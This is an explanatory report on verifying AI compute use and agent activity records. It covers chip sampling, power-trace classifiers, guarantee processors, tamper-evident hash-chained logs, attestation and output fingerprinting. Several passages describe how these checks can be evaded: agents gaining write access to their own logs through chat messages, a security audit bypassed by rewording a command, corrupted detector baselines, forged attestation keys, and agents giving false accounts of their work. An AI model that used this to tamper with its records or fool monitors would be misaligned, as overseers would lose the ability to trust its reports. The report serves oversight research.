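The fifth step is the least secure. Other researchers had already fooled an earlier version of this check with forged transcripts, and Shavit leaves a provably secure version to future work. The second step also has gaps. The firmware cannot readily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Many chips already sold also lack the necessary security features.

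### How many chips to inspect

Random inspection is practical because inspectors need to find only one chip from a forbidden run. Suppose that 1 percent of an owner's chips took part. A randomly chosen chip has a 0.99 chance of being innocent, so the probability that 300 inspections find at least one guilty chip is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The number of inspections needed depends on the share of chips involved and, for large fleets, very little on fleet size. The same 300 inspections work about as well for a million chips as for 50,000. If only 0.1 percent of the chips took part, inspectors would need about 3,000 inspections.

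Shavit's formula also allows for chips that were used in a violation but took no snapshot. If a chip takes f snapshots a day on average, at random times, the chance that it takes at least one in T days is 1 − e^(−fT). With one snapshot every ten days and a 30-day period, that chance is 95 percent. The share of chips holding evidence then falls from 1 percent to 0.95 percent, and the chance that 300 inspections find at least one of them is 94 percent. Fourteen more inspections bring the chance of detection back to the original 95 percent.

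Larger training runs are easier to catch because they occupy more chips. Shavit calculates that a 90 percent chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would take about 24,300 inspections a year for an owner of 100,000 chips. A run 400 times larger would take 60 inspections. For a worldwide stock of ten million chips and runs of about 10²⁵ operations, Shavit estimates 232,000 inspections a year. About 232 inspectors could carry these out, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

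All these figures hold only if the owner cannot predict which chips the inspectors will choose and the directory is complete, since inspectors would never sample a secret stock of chips missing from it.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

Inspectors could also use "compute accounting", which Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, lets inspectors check it, and then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. For example, a data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirm what the chips did for 7 million of them, the remaining 200,000 are too few for a forbidden run that needs a million. The run could still have been split across several data centres, so inspectors would have to add up the unexplained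 chip-hours from all of them.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a verifier must confirm that the declared work took place as described, and that no undeclared work took place in either known or hidden data centres. The verifier can check the declared work by rerunning samples of it. Detecting undeclared work requires an independent estimate of the total computation, which power measurements constrain only loosely. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculate that power measurements alone leave room for a large amount of hidden computation, because the energy used per operation varies widely, although rerunning the declared work narrows the range considerably.

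### Recognising training by its traces

Some rules concern the kind of work a chip does rather than the amount. An agreement might ban large training runs but allow inference, in which a trained model answers requests. Training involves processing data, calculating changes to the model's weights and applying them. Inference does not update the weights, so the two produce different patterns of memory use and power draw. Workload classification uses these patterns to identify the kind of work a chip is doing.

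Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier on the nine counters, using 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy, but misclassified about 3 percent of other runs as training. Accuracy was between 43 and 87 percent for the most difficult disguised workloads, which were of types missing from its training data. The classifier also depends on genuine counter readings. A cloud company can get these when it monitors its tenants, because the tenants do not control the host machine. A government that monitors the cloud company would need chips whose counters the company cannot falsify.

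Measuring from outside the chip avoids this dependence. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. An operator can forge or replay the chip's own telemetry, but has to change the computation itself to deceive an inspector who uses their own probe. Every disguise they tested slowed training by at least 28 percent.

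Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a detector only on declared work. It flags everything else, so the inspector needs no examples of cheating. On one H200 running a small model, it found all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The detector's results depend on the reference recording it learns from. When Kimpson left idle periods out of that recording, the detector was in alarm for 99.97 percent of idle time, an obvious failure. A corrupt recording is more dangerous, because if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording, the detector can learn to accept training as normal and raise no alarm. Inspectors can test the detector by running training of their own, but Kimpson found that this does not expose every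 such failure.

Putting a probe on every chip would be a large undertaking. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) ask whether a single power meter for a whole facility could detect training instead. Chips that train a model together alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and the building's power draw rises and falls with them. In simulations, a meter that took two readings a second detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. Other equipment with a similar rhythm would also trigger a detection, because the method responds to any such regular cycle in the power draw. Nobody has yet tried it on measurements from a real facility of this kind.

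### Guarantee processors and network taps

Power readings reveal little about which model a chip trained or on what data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device called FlexHEG that could establish such facts without disclosing the details. Each AI chip shares a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this processor, which can sign statements about what it observed. Processors in different machines can combine their observations into a single claim, such as that a model's training used fewer than a given number of operations, without revealing the exact figure. If someone tries to open the enclosure, it erases the secret key that makes the signatures credible.

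The processor could also enforce rules, for example by blocking an unlicensed training run. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and rule complexity. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one variant in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

Network taps would monitor a data centre's connections without requiring changes to its chips. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a gateway for all the cables between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway computes hashes of all the data that passes through and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility,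 which checks them against the declared work. If 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one.

Neither side has to trust the other's equipment. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave the building. The gateway also rewrites the technical details of each message, such as its exact timing, because someone could hide a signal in them. This makes it hard to get the results of a secret computation out of the data centre, but does not stop the computation itself. Cankaya and colleagues assume that guards or cameras prevent anyone from laying another cable or carrying the results out by hand. Their gateway is still a design, and they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

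### Published ratings and the law in late 2026

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they were to use. A mechanism rated "near-term" needs engineering but no basic research, while one rated "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud usage and billing records | Deployable now |
| Physical inspection of data centres | Deployable now |
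| Facility power monitoring | Deployable now for coarse detection; near-term for identifying AI work |
| Workload classification | Deployable now with cooperative operators; near-term against evasion |
| Checking a chip's location by signal delay | Near-term |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Shavit's training transcripts | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D |

The mechanisms at the top mostly serve a regulator who can rely on some cooperation, while rival governments would need those at the bottom. Ansari cites an estimate that counting operations on the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have the feature. Baker and colleagues also expect that a determined state could get around both on-chip and off-chip methods until research advances. Kimpson's results came after Ansari's ratings and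 strengthen the case for outside sensors, but a test on a single chip does not show that they would work across a data centre.

Governments have so far relied on what companies report. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had no independent technical means of verifying how much computation a developer reports using for training. The US Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill, is the closest thing to a hardware mandate. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that a House committee approved the bill in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China.

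The Chip Security Act would require exporters to secure advanced chips with a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion, such as inspections, company attestations or signals that reveal a chip's location. It concerns where a chip is rather than what it computes. In mid-November 2026, the bill was still under negotiation as a possible part of the annual defence act. An amendment text that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June would allow the Commerce Department to require reports of failed checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a lay reader's critique, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections instead of random ones. The objection is sound, since an owner who knows the date can move chips beforehand, and the sampling arithmetic then no longer applies.

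The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is feasible. Its US trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster recalls Nvidia staff responding in private, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

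### Heavy use and hidden runs

Even perfect hardware records would leave some incidents unexplained. Suppose two agents use the same model on the same chips for the same number of hours. One checks a hospital's software for flaws at the hospital's request, and the other looks for a way to break in. Their counters, power draw and scheduler entries could be practically identical. Shavit makes the same point about training, where beneficial and criminal models need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. To tell which agent was harmful, an investigator needs the instructions, the tool calls and evidence of who authorised them, all of which belong in the application record.

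The application record has the opposite weakness, because whoever controls the application can leave a run out. Suppose a company's application logs for one weekend account for 300 chip-hours, but the scheduler recorded 420 and the power readings are consistent with the higher figure. The application logs are then missing 120 chip-hours of use. The network records might also show a large transfer to an outside address on Sunday night. These records don't identify the work, which could have been a maintenance test, but they give the company a specific gap to explain.

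This comparison can reveal only large omissions. One agent's requests may share a chip with hundreds of others, so a missing session of a few minutes would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in chip use. The comparison also requires chip and power records. The financial advisory firm rents its assistant, so it would have to get these records from the provider or the provider's cloud company.

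### Trade secrets and new points of attack

Companies can object that hardware records would expose their secrets and give attackers more targets. There is good evidence for the first concern. Gargiulo and Kulp, who propose an outside probe, cite research that recovered a model's structure and weights from similar physical signals, and other work that reconstructed users' text from a model's internal routing. A sensor installed for inspection could therefore also be used for spying. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, add that governments could use such mechanisms to expand surveillance.

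Recording less detail may reduce this risk. Gargiulo and Kulp took ten million readings a second, but their classifier lost little accuracy when they reduced the rate 256-fold, and the simulated facility meter needed only two readings a second. Less frequent readings should reveal less about a model, although neither study tested how much an attacker could still learn. Hashes also help, because they let an operator commit to its data without handing them over, as in Shavit's scheme and the network gateway. When a verifier asks to check the data behind a hash, however, the data must go to a facility that both sides trust, and that facility would be an attractive target.

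The second concern is most serious for devices that can control a chip. A guarantee processor monitors everything that enters and leaves the chip, and in one version of the design it stops the chip unless it receives regular firmware updates. Anyone who signs the updates or steals the signing key could then shut down a data centre. Petrie and colleagues propose using designs that anyone can inspect and letting several governments share control of the rules. Ansari doubts that better engineering can resolve the concern, because countries that import chips are unlikely to accept a foreign off switch.

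An outside power meter adds little new risk because it cannot control the chip. Scheduler and billing records also add little, since operators already hold them, but they give an inspector the least protection against a dishonest operator.

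## Making alterations and gaps in a record detectable

The last row of the financial assistant's sample transaction record shows that nobody requested human approval. Someone at the firm could change that row to show an approval, or delete entries that look bad, before giving the log to a regulator. Cryptographers have worked on ways to detect such changes since the 1990s, and most of their methods add little overhead. These methods are much less effective at detecting events that were never logged or entries that were false from the start.

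### Four properties of a record

A record has integrity if nobody has altered it since the system wrote it. It is authentic if it comes from the stated source, complete if it includes every event it should cover, and true if its entries were accurate when written. Any one of these can hold while the other three fail.

| Property | A case in which only this property holds |
|---|---|
| Integrity | A fraudster invents an order history, leaves out several real orders, and locks the file in an archive where nobody can change it |
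| Authenticity | The firm's recorder did produce the log, but it read amounts from a faulty source and crashed for an hour, and a clerk later changed a date |
| Completeness | An employee types up a list of every order with the wrong amounts, passes it off as the recorder's output, and later edits it |
| Truth | An employee correctly notes down a few of the orders, and somebody passes an edited copy off as the recorder's log |

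Authenticity can fail in an otherwise sound log when an agent logs in with a person's password. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, warns that the agent's actions then look the same as the person's in every audit log. Members of the foundation report finding AI assistants at private equity firms that sign in to document stores and email this way.

Giving each agent its own identity and signing key solves part of the problem. A digital signature proves that whoever held the key signed the entry. Surapani and colleagues point out that it cannot prove that the person who delegated the task intended this particular action, because the model's reasoning between instruction and result leaves no cryptographic record. In a 2026 industry survey that the review cites, only 28 percent of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible human in all their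 systems.

### Hash chains

A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if any part of the data changes. In a hash chain, each entry includes the previous entry's hash, and its own hash is computed from both that value and its content. The example below uses invented four-character hashes, while the common SHA-256 method produces 32 bytes.

| Entry | Content | Previous entry's hash | This entry's hash |
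|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Client asks for lower-risk investments | 0000 | a41f |
| 2 | Human approval: none requested | a41f | 7c02 |
| 3 | Order placed: Product Q, €48,000 | 7c02 | e95b |
| 4 | Client asks to cancel the order | e95b | 30d8 |

If somebody changes entry 2 to "approved by adviser", an auditor who recalculates its hash will get 1b66, but entry 3 still contains 7c02. The mismatch shows that something at or before this point has changed.

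A careful forger would put 1b66 into entry 3. That changes the hash of entry 3, so the forger must also update entry 4, whose own hash then changes from 30d8 to, say, 58ae. The forged chain is now consistent, and nobody could detect the change from the log alone. But an auditor who had noted 30d8 beforehand would see that the final hash had changed.

Deleting entries from the end of the log takes less work. If somebody deletes entry 4, the client's request to cancel disappears, but the hashes in the first three entries still match because no later entry refers to the missing one. To detect the deletion, the auditor again needs to know either the final hash or the number of entries from a source outside the log. A hash chain therefore makes it possible to protect a whole log by keeping one short value where a forger can't change it.

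### Forward integrity

An intruder who takes over a machine can usually read any key stored on it. If the same key protects every log entry, the intruder can rewrite the whole log. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee (1997) defined forward integrity, which a log has if an attacker who breaks in cannot forge entries from before the break-in. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey built a logging scheme on the same idea and published it in full in 1999.

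In their scheme, the recorder and a trusted outside party start with the same secret key. The recorder uses the current key to calculate a tag for the entry, which nobody without that key can produce. It then replaces the key with a hash of it and erases the old one:

next key = hash(current key)

A hash cannot feasibly be reversed, so an intruder who arrives after entry 1,000 finds key 1,001 but cannot work out any earlier key. The intruder can forge entries from 1,001 onwards but cannot alter earlier entries and give them valid tags. The outside party still has the first key and uses it to calculate every later key and check each tag.

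The intruder could also delete the last hundred entries, but would then need key 901 to continue the log, and that key no longer exists on the machine. The log would stop at entry 900 while the system kept running, and anyone who expected further entries would notice.

The scheme depends on the recorder erasing its old keys, including any copies in backups. It protects against intruders but not against the recorder's owner. If the advisory firm set up the recorder itself, it could have kept the first key and could use it to rewrite the whole record.

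### Merkle trees and outside witnesses

To check one entry in a hash chain against the latest hash, an auditor must work through every entry in between. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker. The recorder hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, called the root, remains. To prove that entry 2 belongs to the four-entry log above, the firm supplies the hash of entry 1 and the combined hash of entries 3 and 4. The auditor hashes entry 2, hashes the result together with the hash of entry 1, then hashes that result together with the combined hash of entries 3 and 4, and checks that the final hash equals the root.

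Each further level doubles the number of entries and adds one hash to the proof. Twenty levels are enough for 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, so proving that one entry belongs to a log of a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The auditor doesn't need to see any other entry, which matters when those entries concern other clients.

Certificate Transparency, which Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper specified in 2013, uses Merkle trees to record the certificates that authenticate websites. An issuer that makes a mistake or is hacked can certify an impostor's site. Issuers therefore submit certificates to public logs, where website owners can look for certificates they never requested. Each log regularly signs the current root of its tree and can produce a consistency proof, a short list of hashes showing that a newer tree contains an older one unchanged, with new entries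 only at the end.

A dishonest log operator can also keep two versions of the log and show each to a different audience. Each version passes every check that a single reader can make, but readers can detect the deception by comparing roots. An outside witness helps them do this. It keeps the last root it saw, accepts a new one only with a valid consistency proof, and lets others see what it accepted. A regulator, an auditor or a competitor could act as the witness for an AI deployer without reading any conversations, because a witness receives only roots. A timestamping authority offers a simpler service, signing a hash together with the current time to prove that the data existed by then.

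### Storage and the route to it

Hashes and witnesses reveal that an entry has been changed or deleted, but they cannot restore it. Write-once storage prevents that loss by blocking anyone from overwriting or deleting a file until a set date. The physical version is a disc that a drive can write only once. Cloud companies offer the same protection through a software lock, which is only as strong as the rules about who may lift it early. A false entry that reaches the archive stays there too, so entries also need protection on their way there.

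Many agents can reach their own logs. In May 2026, Pirch and colleagues attacked the log files of four open-source agents by sending the agents messages, as an ordinary chat partner would. They gained improper write access to the logs of OpenClaw, NemoClaw and IronClaw, although IronClaw's developers had made security a main aim. They had up to three attempts at each agent and counted an attack as successful if any attempt worked. They failed only against Nanobot, which also had no special protection for its logs. Its sandbox, which restricts the files the agent can reach, may have made the difference. The researchers also evaded OpenClaw's security audit function because it detected one dangerous command only when the command was written in a particular way.

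Their remedy comes from operating systems, which let programs add to a log without letting them rewrite it. Only the runtime, the part of the scaffold that carries out the model's requests, should be able to write to the log, and the storage should be append-only or tamper-evident. A deployer can also have the runtime send each entry immediately to a separate machine for which the agent has no password. An agent that later takes over its own machine could then alter only the local copy of the entries already sent.

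In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued voluntary guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" is the US administration's current name for AI. The guidance advises developers to route any network access an agent needs through a monitored gateway. Such a gateway can write its own log outside the agent's control. The guidance also advises developers to design their security on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit faulty settings.

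### Finding missing entries

Sequence numbers are the simplest check for completeness. If entry 41 is followed by entry 43, somebody has removed entry 42 or the recorder has lost it. But the recorder normally assigns the number when an event arrives, so an event that never arrives leaves no gap. It is more useful for the tool to number each call it receives, because the tool's count goes up even if the recorder missed the call.

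A heartbeat is an entry that the recorder writes at fixed intervals even when nothing happens. Without heartbeats, a quiet hour looks the same as an hour with the recorder switched off. If the recorder writes one every minute and the assistant ran until noon, a log that ends at 09:42 is missing 138 heartbeats. Heartbeats can also show that somebody has cut a log short, if the auditor knows how long the system ran. They cannot show whether a recorder that kept running skipped selected events.

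Investigators can find skipped events by reconciling two logs of the same activity made by different systems. If the assistant's log contains 212 orders for October and the broker's contains 214, at least two orders reached the broker by a route that the recorder did not cover. Investigators should match the orders one by one rather than compare totals, since a missing order and an invented one would cancel out. They also have to allow for differences between clocks, which can put an order placed around midnight on 31 October into different months in the two logs. Comparing application logs with chip-hours works the same way but can reveal only much larger omissions.

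The two logs must be independent. If the broker's log is a file that the firm's scaffold sends each night, an order that the scaffold omits will be missing from both. The best second log belongs to an organisation with a different interest in the outcome. Even then, an action that went through neither system, such as a message sent from an unmonitored account, will not appear in either log.

### Agent Flight Recorder

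Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combined several of these methods in a working prototype for AI agents. The recorder intercepts each tool call and writes an event covering the proposed action, the policy check, any human approval, what ran, what changed, and where the content, code and authority came from. It links the events in a hash chain. After every 100 events, which form an "epoch", it builds a Merkle tree and combines the new root with the previous epoch's value:

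epoch value = hash(new Merkle root, previous epoch value)

It then publishes the epoch value on a public blockchain, which is called anchoring. If someone deletes a whole epoch, the next epoch refers to a value that no longer matches anything in the record.

The events' full content can stay in separate, encrypted storage, with a different key for each event. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can read only those events. This works if the firm cooperates, but if a court orders the firm to hand over an epoch's key, whoever receives it can open every event in that epoch.

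The recorder deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that reasoning traces vary between providers, raise privacy and intellectual property concerns, and may be subject to contracts that forbid logging them. These are reasonable grounds, but the omission is a serious loss. Ezell and colleagues count reasoning traces among the few sources of evidence on an agent's errors of judgement.

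The tests used an artificial log of 10,000 events. The researchers tampered with it at ten positions, including the last two events, and added one layer of protection at a time. The table gives the share of attacks that each version detected.

| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
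| Swapping events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed a changed or deleted event only when it was the final one, for the same reason that cutting off entry 4 went unnoticed in the example above. The chain never exposed a second version of the log, because each version was internally consistent. None of the set-ups raised a false alarm. However, the perfect scores are weak evidence of how the set-ups would perform against a determined forger. The chain caught changed events only because the later hashes still had their old values, so the simulated attacker had not recalculated them. Someone who controlled the machine could recalculate both the chain and the Merkle trees, and then only the anchored value would expose the forgery.

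The full system adds little overhead to plain logging. Plain logging took a median of 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes per event, and the full system took 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes. (The abstract describes the full system's figures as additions, but they are totals.) The extra 240 bytes are few compared with the roughly 25,000 bytes that the 6,212 tokens of input text in the financial assistant's sample record would fill. About one event in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to prepare and sign a blockchain transaction, which a live system could do in the background. On 38 events from real runs of a coding agent, the full system added about 14 microseconds per event.

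The structured events were also easier to search. In one test, a text search of the plain log for policy checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only the relevant event. This improvement came from the fields rather than the cryptography, and the researchers acknowledge that they compared their recorder with a plain log, not with a mature audit product.

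Bindschaedler and colleagues do not aim to guarantee that the record is complete. If an action bypasses the recorder, no hash is missing and the record looks intact. They suggest running the tool gateway inside protected hardware that can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software it loaded. An outsider could then check that the gateway was running the published recording code. This would make the recorder harder to bypass, but they have not built it, and anyone with a stolen attestation key could defeat it.

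### Logs without a blockchain

Several products and papers present a blockchain as the natural foundation for trustworthy AI logs. A blockchain is a ledger shared by many computers so that no single party can easily rewrite it. Here, it puts the epoch value beyond the operator's control. This protection is needed because, at the prototype's speed, a forger could record a new history of 100,000 events in about five seconds.

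A firm could get the same outside evidence by sending each root to its auditor, having a timestamping authority sign it, submitting it to a public transparency log, or printing it in a newspaper. Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves conclude that a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler when two organisations have agreed on an auditor. They reserve the blockchain for disputes between parties that never agreed on whom to trust. Amazon's CloudTrail, a logging service for its cloud customers, publishes chained digests of its logs, but without outside evidence, a customer in a dispute with Amazon would have to trust Amazon's own digests.

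Even then, the verifier has to know beforehand which blockchain account belongs to the recorder. Otherwise, the firm could anchor an honest log from one account and a flattering one from another, then point to whichever suited it. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore have each operator publish its account separately, for example in a signed statement. The parties must also arrange for somebody to keep the events, since the blockchain contains only 32-byte values. If the events are lost, the anchor proves only that a log existed.

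Cost is a weak objection to anchoring logs on a blockchain. Using measurements from a test network and assumed prices, the researchers estimate that anchoring 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain, but $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Anchoring more often costs more but leaves less time for undetected changes. At one event a second, anchoring every 10 events leaves ten seconds and costs $22.95 on the cheaper network for the same 100,000 events, while anchoring every 1,000 leaves about 17 minutes and costs $0.23. The study did not compare the blockchain with signed digests or timestamps, so it does not show that a blockchain works better. Most deployers need to give the root to a witness they do not control before anyone has a reason to change the log, but that witness does not have to be a blockchain.

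### What NIST has asked about agent logs

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) has asked questions about this subject but has not yet set requirements. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (February 2026) asked how agents could record their actions and intentions "in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner", and how to tie an agent's actions to a human's authorisation so that nobody can later deny either. The NCCoE's proposed project would link each action to the identity of the agent that took it and track where prompts and data came from. At first, it would cover agents inside companies and exclude those from untrusted outside sources.

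The wording calls for more than current methods can deliver. Hash chains and witnesses make a log tamper-evident, which is weaker than tamper-proof. The first question is also worded as if agents write their own logs. The attacks by Pirch and colleagues are a good reason to have the logs written by something the agent cannot reach.

Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses. In November 2026, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page still invited comments. That month, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) bulletin listed monitoring and evidence collection among areas for future work. Internet standards are at a similar stage. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of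 the internet's technical standards, held an exploratory session on tracing agents' delegations and interactions at its San Francisco meeting. The task force has also received a draft format for agent logs with hash chains and optional signatures. Deployers who want verifiable logs in late 2026 therefore have to choose their own design.

### Chain of custody and US evidence rules

Chain of custody is documentation of who held a piece of evidence, and when, from collection to use. An examiner who copies the firm's log records the time, the machine and the copying tool, and calculates a hash of the original and of the copy. Everyone who later takes over the copy signs for it and can recalculate the hash. If the examiner collects the log on 3 November, these documents cover only the time from then on. For the period between the order of 14 October and the collection, the regulator depends on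 the hash chain and on any root that a witness received.

In US federal courts, a party that offers a record as evidence must first show that it is what the party claims it to be. This used to require a live witness in many cases, even when nobody seriously doubted the record. Since December 2017, two additions to the Federal Rules of Evidence have allowed a written certification from a qualified person instead:

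- Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic process or system generated. The person certifies that the process or system produces an accurate result.
- Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file. The person certifies that a process of digital identification, usually a comparison of hashes, confirmed the copy.

In the firm's case, an engineer who knows the recorder could certify the log under the first rule, and the examiner could certify the copy under the second. The party offering the record must give its opponent written notice beforehand and make the record and the certification available, so that the opponent has a fair chance to challenge them. Neither rule requires a hash chain or a blockchain.

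The certification settles only whether the record is authentic. The opponent can still argue that the record is irrelevant, contains inadmissible hearsay, or is wrong. An honest examiner could certify a perfect copy of a log that somebody had altered the week before. Similarly, an engineer who certifies that the recorder accurately captures a model's messages is not vouching for what those messages say.

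### An intact chain of false entries

Suppose a programming error makes the firm's scaffold write "client consent: verified" for every order, whether or not a check ran. Over a month, the recorder produces 5,000 such entries, chains them, sends the roots to an outside witness and stores everything on write-once media. The log would pass every test in this section. It would have integrity and authenticity, and it might well be complete, but its entries could not show whether consent had been verified for any order.

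An intruder who controls the recorder can have it sign anything from then on, and an agent can supply a false account of its own work. In either case, the record can pass verification and still be false. The cryptography can make matters worse if a court or regulator takes "verified" to mean "true".

To reduce the risk, the consent field could contain the consent database's reply and the time of the query, instead of a word supplied by the scaffold. The reply can be wrong too, but an investigator can compare it with the database's own log. If that log shows no queries on 14 October, at least one of the two records is wrong.

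The firm cannot correct its false entries without being detected, because the witness holds the old roots. Investigators can search the intact log for the first order that has no matching query in the database, and see which version of the scaffold was running when that order appeared.

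## Identifying the model that ran and replaying the incident

The financial assistant's record lists the model as advisor-large-2026-08-01. The provider chose that name, and the firm cannot check which model ran under it. To find out why the assistant placed the order, investigators may want to replay the incident with one thing changed, such as the text of document 417. They would learn little from the replay unless they used the same model that ran on 14 October.

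### What a model's name leaves open

A product name does not identify exactly which model ran, because a provider can change the system without changing the name. The provider can replace the model's weights, compress them to save memory, or add an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights that specialises the model for one job. It can also edit its own system prompt, change how the server samples each token, or route easy questions to a cheaper model.

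Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that hidden routing and silent updates make past behaviour hard to reproduce. An investigator with no access to the provider's systems can preserve the inputs, outputs, timestamps and stated version. They list proving which version actually ran as an open problem.

Even an accurate model name can refer to more than one system. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 with its filters against cyber misuse switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the model is not commercially available in that configuration.

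A transcript can also contain text from several models. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found refusals to continue in the reasoning summaries of 15 to 45 percent of their test transcripts, depending on the model. They think these refusals came from the separate model that writes the summaries. An investigator who attributed every line to Mythos 5 might wrongly conclude that it had refused the task.

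### Attestation step by step

With attestation, the verifier relies on a signed statement from hardware instead of the provider's word. The process has four steps:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and issues a certificate that lets others recognise the key's signatures.
2. As the machine starts, each piece of software calculates a hash of the next piece before handing over control. The hardware stores these hashes, called measurements, where later software cannot overwrite them.
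3. A verifier sends a fresh random number. The chip signs a report containing the measurements and that number, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurements with those of software it has approved.

Nvidia's data-centre chips have supported attestation since the H100 generation, and recent server processors from Intel and AMD can attest to the software in a virtual machine. The Nvidia chip's report covers its firmware and security settings but not the model. To identify the model, attested software on the host machine must hash the weight files as it loads them and include the hash in a signed statement. The verifier needs a trustworthy hash to compare it with, such as one that the provider gave an auditor when it released the model.

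If the provider has such a statement from 14 October, it proves that a certain machine had loaded certain weights, but not that this machine answered the firm's request. The attested software could provide that link by signing each answer with a key that never leaves the machine. The provider would also need to hash any adapter and the system prompt separately. A statement made in November would cover only what the machine had loaded in November. Attestation also cannot establish that a model is sound, because poisoned weights have a valid hash too.

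Whoever runs the data centre can also attack the hardware directly. In October 2025, TEE.fail showed that someone with equipment costing under $1,000 could read the data passing between a server's processor and its memory, extract attestation keys and then forge reports. O'Gara and colleagues list resistance to physical tampering, possibly by governments, as an open challenge for hardware checks. Guarantee processors are one proposed solution.

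### Testing an answer against a claimed model

Other methods check the model's output rather than the machine it ran on. In TOPLOC (Ong et al., January 2025), the server saves a fingerprint of the largest values inside the model as it generates text, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A verifier with a copy of the weights the server claims to have used runs the finished text through them and compares the values, allowing for small rounding differences. Checking is faster than generating the text because the model can process all the tokens at once. In the paper's tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms.

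A dishonest provider could still write an answer with a cheap model and then run the text through the claimed model to produce the fingerprint. DiFR, which Karvonen and colleagues published in November 2025, makes this harder. A server normally uses random numbers to pick among several likely tokens, so many different texts could be honest output. In the main version of DiFR, the server draws those numbers from a seed that the verifier also knows. The verifier can then predict nearly every token the claimed model should have produced, and text from another model soon departs from the prediction. With 300 tokens of output, the test almost perfectly distinguished a full model from a copy whose weights were compressed to four bits each.

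Both methods require the weights, which customers of commercial models seldom have. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a statistical test that compares only the texts that two systems produce. They applied it to 31 services offering Meta's openly published Llama models, and 11 produced a different distribution of answers than Meta's weights did. The cause might be undisclosed compression or a configuration error, and the test cannot distinguish between them.

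The advisory firm could use the same idea without a reference copy if it had sent the model a fixed set of prompts every week and kept the answers. A sudden shift in the distribution of answers would help date an unannounced update, but it would not identify either version. Even the stronger methods show only that an answer is consistent with the claimed model, and a very slightly altered copy might also pass.

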